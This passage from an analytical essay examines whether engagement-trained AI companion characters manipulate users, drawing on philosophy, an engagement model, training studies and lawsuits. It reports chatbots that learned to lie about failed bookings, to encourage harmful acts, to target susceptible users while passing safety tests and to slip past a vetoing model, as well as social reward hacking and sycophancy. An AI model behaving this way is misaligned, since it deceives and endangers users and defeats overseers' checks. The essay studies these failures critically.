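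However, people don't blame orchids for manipulating insects. Defining manipulation by its mechanism can show that users have a complaint without showing who wronged them, so assigning blame still requires the argument about the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a compromise, on which software manipulates only in a looser sense or has "manipulation-like" influence. The choice between these terms is mostly a matter of wording for a user lying awake over a character's feelings.

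Klenk also suggests that machines may be unable to avoid manipulating people, since they can't aim to show anyone reasons if they can't grasp what a reason is. This argument is weaker now that language models can explain why someone with an early start should go to bed. Even if they don't grasp reasons as people do, a company can train them to give good ones.

### Consent, and ordinary persuasion

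Users who accept terms of service that mention "personalised experiences" have not thereby agreed to guilt trips at bedtime, though a company could argue that they agreed to all this when they signed up. Ethicists also commonly hold that manipulation undermines consent, so a company can't rely on consent that its character obtained by pleading. Someone who calmly chooses a jealous character from a clear menu has given much better consent, provided she can change the setting without arguing with the character.

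A user's consent can even be a reason for emotional pressure. Suppose a user asks her character to be strict about bedtime, and at midnight it says, "You promised me you'd sleep." The guilt is as misplaced as before, but now it supports her own decision and somewhat reduces the company's engagement, so the charge of exploitation fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in which a friend manipulates a woman into keeping her resolution to stay away from an abusive partner. Most people would think the friend was justified, but would still prefer that he help her honestly if he could.

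The most general objection is that these arguments condemn too much. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation and deception are common in human life and often benign, and that romantic love may even require some. For example, people dress up for a first date, hide their nerves and wait an hour before answering a message. Shlomo Cohen goes further, arguing that manipulation isn't typically bad, because it includes much of the tact that makes social life bearable. Noggle thinks manipulation is bad because it leads people to make mistakes, and mistakes are bad. *Manipulation*, by De Marco and Davies, introduces a debate between Cohen and Noggle planned for a September 2026 journal issue, so the matter is not settled.

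Critics of AI characters can grant that charm is often harmless and still point to differences between a date and a product. Two people on a date are both trying to impress, both can get hurt, and each knows roughly what the other is doing. In a conversation with a companion app, only the user can lose sleep, and the company may have tested the character's lines on thousands of people before her. But if that kind of advantage makes the influence wrong, the critics may really be objecting to unfairness and using "manipulation" as a convenient name for it. Sophie Gibert similarly argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right.

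The comparison with novels needs a different answer. A cliffhanger that keeps a reader up also gives her a reason to stay up, because she wants the next chapter and gets it. A character that says it will be lonely gives the user no such reason to stay, since staying relieves a guilt that the character has just caused.

By this standard, it is unclear whether some replies to a goodbye are manipulative. De Freitas and colleagues count guilt, pressure to respond and appeals to the fear of missing out as manipulation. But a character that says it has "one more thing" to tell the user might have a good ending to their shared story, in which case it is doing what the novelist does. If there was nothing to tell and the model makes something up when the user asks, it has given the user a false reason to stay.

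## The view that engagement is the wrong training target

An AI character that promises "one more thing" when it has nothing more to tell may have learned to do so because users answer lines like that. People who blame the training target think attention is a poor proxy for what users want. They don't think holding attention is wrong in itself, since a good character also does that. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) traces several emotional harms of chatbots to training that rewards engagement, agreement and satisfaction instead of accuracy or long-term wellbeing. On this view, even a company that sincerely wants to please its users can harm them.

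### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. Their mathematical model puts a company in the host's position, where it wants to make users happy but sees only what they do.

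In the model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of one person. Kleinberg and colleagues had feeds of posts and videos in mind, but the same sums work for a character's replies. They depend on four numbers:

- *v* is the average value of a reply to the reflective self while she still wants to talk.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each reply, that the reflective self wants another.
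- *p* is the chance that a reply hooks the impulsive self, which goes straight on to the next one without consulting the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) replies on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. Once she has had enough, she can leave only when a reply fails to hook the impulsive self. She therefore stays for another *p*/(1 − *p*) replies on average, and each costs her *W*. The expected number of replies *T* and their total value to her *S* are

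*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If *S* would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all.

In this example, *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, so she wants five replies and gains 1 from each. The table shows the effect of making the character more moreish while everything else stays the same.

| Moreishness *p* | Replies per visit | Value to the reflective self |
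|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

As *p* goes from 0 to 0.8, visits grow from five replies to nine while the user loses four-fifths of the benefit. The company would also see nine replies per visit if it left *p* at 0 and made the character interesting enough to raise *q* to 8/9, but the visit would then be worth 9 to the user instead of 1. The company can't tell from the length of the visit which of these has happened.

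In this model, a company can take away nearly all the value a user gets from its product before she leaves, and its engagement figures improve until she does. Defenders of engagement say that people leave products that make them unhappy. This holds in the model, because the user's reflective self knows what an average visit is worth and quits when that value is negative.

Making a character less moreish doesn't always help, because funnier replies may be both more valuable and harder to stop reading. If *v* rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 2 + *p*, the user is best off when *p* is about 0.55. She then gets 6.2 replies worth 6.5 in total, although 1.2 of them are more than she wanted. A company that maximised the length of visits would raise *p* to about 0.90, where she gets 14.5 replies and no benefit.

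Engagement can be misleading even when users have perfect self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. A character that spreads a simple answer over ten messages has the same effect. They also prove that engagement is a good target if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

The model doesn't show how large *p* is for any real app. It also assumes that the user's reflective preferences are the ones that count, and that what she wants stays the same however long she uses the app.

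### When the character changes what the user wants

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that a long relationship with an AI character can change both what people want and how they judge its replies. If so, the company is training towards a target that its own product changes. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean fitting an AI system to a person's goals while taking account of how the person and the system influence each other.

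Suppose that in January a woman would rather spend Friday evening with friends than with an AI character. By June, after months with a character that is always free and never disagrees, she prefers the character. The app has given her what she wanted in both months, but in June it did so partly by changing what she wanted. If the company checks only whether she gets what she now prefers, it will rate the app a complete success even though the app has made her easier to satisfy.

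Kirk and colleagues call one version of this "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In the social version, a character could use flattery or affection to change a user's preferences so that she talks longer or gives higher ratings, at the expense of her wellbeing. Neither the company nor the user needs to intend this, which makes it harder to notice.

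Friends change each other's tastes too, and someone dragged to a jazz concert by a friend may end up grateful. Kirk and colleagues accept that it is hard to separate legitimate changes from undue influence. They propose judging changes by the basic psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of belonging and connection to others), which don't depend on current preferences. By that standard, the woman is probably worse off if she has lost the patience to sort out a quarrel with a friend, but she may be better off if talking to the character made her less nervous about seeing people.

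They also want systems that help users notice changes they wouldn't endorse on reflection. This is difficult because by June the character has already influenced the person doing the reflecting. It might help to ask her in January which parts of her life she wants to protect, and show her the answer later.

### What models learned from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first papers to show experimentally that language models trained on user feedback can learn to manipulate users. Researchers had already found similar incentives in recommender systems. At about the same time as the 2024 paper, another team found that training on human judgements could teach models to mislead the people judging them.

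Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and, according to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the team's own summary, rated each reply from the user's point of view on a ten-point scale. The researchers trained the chatbot towards conversations with especially high ratings and away from those with especially low ones, then repeated this with new conversations. The ratings measured satisfaction, not time spent, so the experiments test the general worry about proxies more directly than they test engagement.

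In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and rated it highly if it approved. The chatbot learned to encourage them and even advise them on how to do it. In another, users asked a chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without their knowledge. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the chatbot learned to say it had made the booking, or to discourage them from travelling. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. It also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

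Not every user of a therapy chatbot wants approval for taking drugs, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2% of users rewarded such approval. Background notes described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. It still identified the susceptible users when the notes didn't describe them as gullible.

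Standard safety tests mostly missed the change. The researchers ran public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores often hardly changed even when every user in training had rewarded bad behaviour. With 2% susceptible users, the model scored the same as before training, because it behaved badly only in response to cues that general-purpose tests don't contain. Testers who read transcripts can miss the problem too. If 2% of users are susceptible, a tester who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

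Two remedies had limited success. The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the therapy chatbot remained harmful, though it did better on the safety tests. They then used another language model to veto harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk people out of travelling, which was harder for the vetoing model to detect.

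Williams and colleagues tested no real people, and they designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour. Language models are also poor stand-ins for people because they write in predictable, cooperative and tidy ways, according to research reviewed in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). Williams and colleagues argue that their result needs only a small minority of real users to reward bad behaviour. That is a good argument that the problem can occur, but it doesn't show how often.

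### Do larger models behave better?

Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the four settings for 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of their simulated users were susceptible, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others.

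In the therapy setting, larger models did much less harm, with a rank correlation between size and harm of −0.84. They did more harm in the advice setting (+0.81) and on political questions (+0.72). The positive correlation in the advice setting disappeared when the researchers told the models they were therapists. Larger models seem better at acting on an explicit reason for caution, but also better at noticing from someone's writing style that they want approval. Companion apps usually tell their models to play a friend or a lover, so the advice setting may be the closer match.

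In the therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training did about as much harm as the smallest chat models, so size alone didn't protect users. The training method also mattered. Williams and colleagues picked the best and worst of 160 conversations in each round, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which mostly reinforces what a model already tends to say. They leave open whether their results hold for frontier models, which are far more capable than any they tested.

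A model can learn a habit that prolongs conversation even if the simulated user doesn't reward harm. Eshuijs and colleagues found that replies containing a question got higher ratings in both the therapy and advice settings.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to increase engagement from simulated social media audiences. Engagement rose by 7.5%, but disinformation rose by 188.6%, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The 188.6% is a relative increase, so disinformation may still have been rare after nearly tripling.

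### A test with real users at Meta

The closest counterpart with real people is a study of Meta's general-purpose assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They trained three versions of the assistant on scores for helpfulness and safety, with no weight on hearts in the first, a small weight in the second and a larger weight in the third.

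In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. Users put hearts on about one reply in a thousand, so the larger gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies.

The assistant became more cheerful and also began saying goodbye for no reason. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to end conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% when hearts had the larger weight, and in some conversations the assistant said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

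This is the opposite of a clingy character, but it has the same kind of cause. The model learned whatever behaviour went with the training signal, whether or not the user wanted to stop talking.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Warning users may not be enough to protect them. *Affective AI Safety* cites a formal result by Chandra and colleagues that sycophancy can draw a perfectly rational user into a spiral of delusion, even if the user has been warned.

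The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the combined changes in the update had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs ratings than Meta's test is about the effect of hearts.

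OpenAI's checks failed much as critics of the training target would expect. The small group who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, and the company had no test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

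OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In August, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that OpenAI cared less about time spent than about whether people left having done what they came for, and announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But OpenAI still tracked retention, meaning whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Someone who enjoyed the flattery might also have come back every day. The three posts don't explain how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction or give any evidence that the changes left users better off.

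### Four other targets

Companies could ask people to rate a conversation later, when the urge to continue has passed. A character can get another message just by asking a question, but people will usually give it a good rating the next morning only if the conversation was worth their time. However, ratings are scarce. A user might answer one survey after 200 replies, which makes it hard to tell which replies helped, and people who have quit in disgust may not answer at all. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model than hearts.

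Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company use the few ratings it has to check its engagement data, not to replace it. In their model, once visits are long enough, ratings rise with length if the user's interest tends to outlast the pull of the replies (*q* greater than *p*), and fall with length if the pull tends to outlast the interest. A company that sees ratings fall as visits get longer has good reason to stop rewarding length.

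Users could also set their own goals, such as half an hour of use a day or two evenings a week with friends, and the company could compare these with what they did. In the worked example, the user wanted five replies and got nine, so this comparison would reveal the problem at once. But minimising unwanted use is a poor target, because unwanted use also falls to zero if she never opens the app. With the funnier character, she was best off with slightly more replies than she had wanted. Goals would work better as limits that users set outside the chat.

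Wellbeing measures come closest to what most people care about. A company could ask users every month about loneliness, sleep or the three needs that Kirk and colleagues list. Because the answers also depend on jobs, illness and the weather, the company would need large randomised groups and trials lasting weeks, such as the four-week experiment in which researchers steered how relationship-seeking a model was. Such trials are too slow to score individual replies, but fast enough to help decide whether to release a new version.

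A penalty for clinging to users is easier to build into training. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) offers a test based on a code of conduct for chatbots. Under the code, a model shouldn't encourage people to see it as human, deepen their attachment or prolong a conversation when this may harm them. A second model could score each reply for such behaviour.

The company can subtract the clinging score from the engagement score or use it as a limit, and the choice can change which reply wins. Suppose a plea to stay scores 10 for engagement and 4 for clinging, while a plain goodbye scores 5 and 0. With subtraction, the plea wins by 6 to 5. If the company instead rejects every reply with a clinging score above 1, the goodbye wins however engaging the plea is. As a fix for needless goodbyes, Han and colleagues similarly suggest rewarding hearts only on replies that are already helpful. Even a strict limit depends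 on how well the model applies it, as the booking chatbot showed when it got round the veto. The easiest rule to check, though also the narrowest, is that the character should say goodbye when the user clearly does.

### Is each of these just another proxy?

All four alternatives are still proxies. A character could learn to make people feel grateful the next morning, or to steer them towards goals they can easily meet. Training on wellbeing scores might teach it to cheer people up just before the monthly survey.

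But some proxies are harder to cheat than others. A character that hasn't helped someone can get a good rating a week later only by leaving a false impression that lasts that long. A company can also keep one measure out of training and use it only as a check, as Meta did with the user tests that exposed version 12's overfitting. For example, a company could train on next-day ratings, keep the wellbeing survey separate, and stop training when ratings rise but wellbeing doesn't.

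Some of these targets are more open to the charge of paternalism than others. A wellbeing scale reflects somebody's idea of a good life, and an adult may prefer an exciting evening to a healthy one. Talk of wellbeing can also easily accompany manipulation. When Williams and colleagues had their therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, and often showed a willingness to deceive people for their own benefit. The example is relevant even if such reasoning doesn't reveal what drives a model.

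Delayed ratings and self-set goals are much less paternalistic, because they rely on the user's own judgement. Training on engagement isn't neutral either, because the company takes the impulsive self's side without asking. If a woman talks to a character for three hours every evening and is still glad of it on reflection, the two-selves model gives no reason to interfere. Kirk and colleagues would also want to know whether the character had led her to feel that way. A company can't settle that with a single rating, though it could ask her whether, before she began, she would have wanted this life.

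A better target than engagement, such as a rating the user gives the next day, doesn't rule out manipulation. If a character lies to keep a user from leaving, and the next day the user is glad they stayed to talk, the rating will reward the lie. A company that still thinks the lie is wrong has to forbid it separately.

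## The view that a habit-forming character is an unsafe product

A family whose heater tips over and starts a fire can sue the maker without showing that anyone deceived them. Some critics want courts to treat AI characters the same way, so that people injured by a character's pleas could sue whether or not the pleas count as manipulation.

### What counts as an unsafe design

Injured people bring three main kinds of claim in American courts:

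- A design defect is a foreseeable danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or removed.
- Failure to warn means not telling users about a danger that the maker knew or should have known about.
- Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and injuring someone as a result.

In many states a company can be liable for a design defect however careful it was, whereas negligence concerns how the company behaved. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

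*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of an injury without it and *L* the size of the loss.

Suppose a character's pleas for users to stay when they say goodbye cause ten serious injuries a year among an app's million users, and a court values each injury at $5 million. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If dropping the pleas would cost the company $2 million a year in subscriptions, the company is negligent if it keeps them. Now suppose the character's memory also causes ten such injuries a year, but each user would pay $60 a year to keep it. Removing it would cost users $60 million a year, which is more than the $50 million loss from injuries, so the company may keep it unless a cheaper change, such as switching memory off for children, would prevent most of the injuries. Nobody has these figures for a real app, so lawyers use documents and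 expert witnesses to argue about them.

### From cigarettes to infinite scroll

In the 1990s almost every American state sued the tobacco industry, and the settlements changed how companies sold cigarettes. Lawyers who wanted to do the same to social media companies were constrained by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. They therefore sued over features the companies had built themselves, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. The table shows how the main cases stood after a year of trials.

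| Case | Main claims | Outcome in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young woman v. Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Negligence, failure to warn | Jury finding, $6 million | Both companies appealed |
| New Mexico v. Meta | Consumer protection, harm to the public | Jury finding, $375 million; judge's order, $567 million | Meta is challenging both |
| States v. Meta, Oakland | Consumer protection, children's privacy | Settlement, up to $17.1 billion | No finding |
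| Two teenagers v. Meta and Snap, Los Angeles | Addictive design that harmed mental health | Settlements | No finding |

The woman in the first case, known in court as Kaley, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jurors had to ignore the content she saw. They also had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, though it didn't have to be the only cause. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had watched its endlessly scrolling short videos for about a minute a day on average.

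Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her, finding that both companies knew their platforms were dangerous to minors, or likely to be, and failed to warn of it. The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, it also found that both acted with malice. Internal records matter a great deal for this kind of finding, because a company can't easily call a danger unforeseeable if it has been measuring it. Researchers at the Knight-Georgetown Institute concluded from the trial documents that Meta and YouTube had tracked the risks of their designs closely.

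The verdict rests on negligence, although people often describe it as the first to hold that social media is a defective product. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had dismissed the strict product-liability claims in 2023 and let the negligence claims go ahead. The jury's finding also covered the design or operation of each platform as a whole, so it doesn't show whether infinite scroll, autoplay or notifications did the damage. Kuhl refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Their lawyers had questioned throughout the trial whether the evidence strayed into content that Section 230 protects.

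The New Mexico jury instead found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety on its platforms. In August a judge there also ruled that Meta had contributed to the state's youth mental health crisis. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that the payment is for treatment and prevention.

A second jury verdict in Los Angeles might have shown whether Kaley's case was typical. But Meta settled during jury selection on 30 October, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap, the only defendant left, settled on 2 November.

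### What Meta agreed to change

Meta settled on 26 August, less than ten days into the Oakland trial. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories as parties. Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion. About $5.3 billion of the combined $18 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar limits and making matching payments.

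The terms, which a judge approved the next day, apply to users under 18. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram that only a parent can lift, and a default block from midnight to 6am. Teenagers will get a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. The apps will hide like counts by default, and teenagers can turn off autoplay and choose a feed that isn't personalised. Rossini (2026) reports in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* that the daily limit and the night block last only five years unless the rivals join in, and that an independent auditor will check compliance for five years of the ten-year agreement.

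Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and a settlement sets no precedent. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier design was negligent, since that would discourage companies from making their products safer. But plaintiffs can sometimes use the improvement to show that a safer design was feasible, if the company denies it.

*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports critics' objections that the deal leaves infinite scroll in place and relies too much on parents. The deal also exempts direct messages from its time limit and night block so that teenagers can keep in touch with family and friends. This gap would matter more for AI characters, because a companion app consists almost entirely of messages. A similar exemption in a settlement about AI characters could remove most of its protection.

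### The Character.AI cases

Lawyers have applied the design argument to chatbots, where Section 230 is a weaker defence because the company's own model writes the replies. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected that defence for chatbots. Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot. Kaley's jurors could consider autoplay without considering the videos, but a character's manner consists largely of what it says.

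Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on the app's characters, and much of her complaint concerned their human-like manner. The characters spoke as "I", claimed to be real people, and had romantic and sexual conversations with a child. Dots on the screen suggested that someone was typing. Garcia's separate allegations about the crisis itself included that the app did not direct her son to help or alert his family when he wrote about suicide.

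In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the case. She was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling wasn't a finding that the app had caused the death. The court had made no such finding by January 2026, when Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. One of the other suits concerned the death of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado.

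Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to the technology at $20 million and is hiring much of the staff. A bankruptcy filing normally freezes lawsuits against a company. If the technology passes to a new owner while the injury claims stay with the old company, the threat of liability will do less to make the next character safer.

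### The claims against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Their complaint names four features that they say fostered dependence on ChatGPT:

- a memory that stored intimate details about him
- flattery that affirmed whatever he felt
- a manner that imitated human empathy
- a tendency to prompt him to continue the conversation

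The parents also allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages but nobody ended the conversation or got him help. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer to the court, the company said that he had considered suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting round its safeguards.

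On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and it seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to model their cases on Florida's complaint.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits in their own courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), these states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised its product as safe when it should have known it was harmful. They cite flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that the company was manipulating users, raising engagement and building dependency. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent.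 Four people filed private suits in San Francisco on the same day, and their lawyers expect these to join the earlier cases that California's courts are handling together.

A state that sues over false advertising has an easier task than the Raines do, because it generally has to show that the company misled consumers, not that a particular feature caused a particular death. Like the New Mexico jury's verdict, a win would therefore be weaker evidence that a habit-forming character is dangerous.

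Regulators have investigated companion products too. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC was gathering information and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. Earlier that year Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million for breaches of privacy law, including the lack of an effective age check, so the fine doesn't establish that the character itself was unsafe.

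### Did the habit or the crisis do the harm?

Much of the most disturbing material in the lawsuits over deaths concerns what a chatbot said to someone who was already suicidal. Any chatbot could answer such a person well or badly, whether it is a dull assistant with no memory or a clingy companion. In October 2026 Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" partly because it didn't reliably refer teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. That would be a serious defect even in a product people used only briefly.

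Plaintiffs argue that dependence leads people to take a crisis to the chatbot first, and keeps them talking to it instead of to someone who could help. OpenAI provided some support for a link between dependence and harm in August 2025, when it acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training weaken. If so, a feature that prolongs conversations also puts more people in conditions where the safeguards are more likely to fail. This makes the link plausible in general, but a jury would still need evidence of it in the particular case.

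The two kinds of failure need different fixes. A company could improve its crisis response with better detection and a referral to a human, and leave the flattery and the prompts unchanged. People who object to habit-forming design would still have a complaint, but they would need to show injuries such as lost sleep or withdrawal from friends. These injuries are more common than deaths but much harder to sue over.

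### The companies' defence

Suicide usually has several causes, and courts traditionally treated it as the person's own act, which relieved others of liability. Statistics alone will rarely settle an individual case. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 teenagers would die by suicide in a year without an app and 13 do with it. If the app prevented no deaths, it caused three of the 13. The chance that it caused any particular one of those deaths is then 23%, well short of the "more likely than not" that civil courts usually require.

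Plaintiffs reply that chat transcripts are better evidence than statistics. Raine's parents have his conversations, whereas a smoker's family could never produce a record of what each cigarette did. Transcripts can show a character discouraging someone from confiding in a parent, but not what that person would have done otherwise.

The companies also argue that unhappy people seek these products out. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them will die whatever the chatbot says, so a death after months of use is weak evidence against the product. But the figure also makes it very hard for OpenAI to claim that such conversations are unforeseeable. A company that advertises a friend to lonely people should also expect lonely customers. The law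 generally makes a defendant who injures an unusually fragile person pay for the whole injury, but the plaintiff must first prove that the defendant caused it.

Another defence is that a conversation isn't a defective object. In 1991 an American appeals court rejected a product-liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The judges reasoned that the ideas in a book aren't a product. If they were, authors and publishers might avoid any subject on which a mistake could hurt someone. Chatbot companies can make the same argument and also claim free-speech protection.

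Garcia's side could answer that the encyclopedia was the same for every reader and didn't remember any of them. Memory, typing dots and the lack of an age check are part of the product before a character says anything, so a court can judge them without judging ideas. Flattery is harder to classify because a single flattering reply is speech, but training a model on a score that rewards flattery is a design decision that affects millions of replies. Plaintiffs will probably do better if they challenge the training and use the transcripts to show its effects.

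The last defence is that a jury hears from a grieving family but not from the users a character helps. A widow who sleeps better after talking to a character could lose it if the company decides that the legal risk is too high. Plaintiffs answer that a design-defect claim asks for a safer character, not its removal, and that without liability the injured family bears the whole loss from a product that others enjoy. This answer is convincing for a character's pleas to stay when users say goodbye, which the widow would hardly miss, but weaker for memory and warmth, which she may value most.

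Liability can also push companies towards the wrong fix. The cheapest way to avoid blame may be a character that ends the conversation as soon as anyone mentions suicide, which could leave a frightened person alone. A court that compares alternative designs properly would also consider a character that stops playing its role but continues the conversation and helps the user get help from another person.

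## Do reward loops make people use apps more than they want to?

When a lawyer calls an app addictive, jurors may take this to mean that people respond to its rewards, that they use it more than they would choose to on reflection, or that they have an addiction. Each claim needs its own evidence. A woman who posts more often when her photographs get more likes is responding to a reward, but she may be happy with how much she posts. A man who watches videos for an hour longer than he meant to every night uses the app too much by his own standards, but he may not have an addiction that a doctor would diagnose.

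### Do likes change how often people post?

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether people post on social media the way laboratory animals press levers for rewards. They analysed just over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

Their model treats the wait between posts as a trade-off. Posting again quickly takes effort, because the user has to find and upload another picture, but waiting means going without the likes that another post would have earned. In simplified form, if τ is the wait, *C* the cost of effort and *R* the average rate at which likes come in, the total cost is

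*C*/τ + *R*τ

which is lowest when τ = √(*C*/*R*). If likes come in twice as fast, the best wait is about 29% shorter. Users don't know *R* in advance, so the model has them learn it from prediction errors.

For about 70% of the Instagram users, this model fitted better than one in which people post at a steady rate whatever the response. They waited about 18% (roughly eight hours) less between posts when their rate of reward was high than when it was low. On the forums, the wait was 8% to 18% shorter.

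Likes and posting could rise together for some other reason, such as a holiday, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They had 176 people post memes on an imitation social network for 25 minutes. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

The experiment is good evidence that likes affect posting, but it tests the rate of reward, not its unpredictability. Both ranges contain ten equally likely numbers, so likes varied equally in both halves and only the average changed. The formula for the best wait also depends only on an average, so someone who gets exactly ten likes for every post should post about as often as someone who gets anywhere from zero to twenty.

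Likes also explain only part of what people do. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined learning from likes with a habit of posting at about the same rate as before, and they fitted better than Lindström and colleagues' model. Habit had more weight among people who posted most often, so changing how an app delivers likes might affect its most frequent posters less than its occasional ones.

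### Has anyone tested unpredictability itself?

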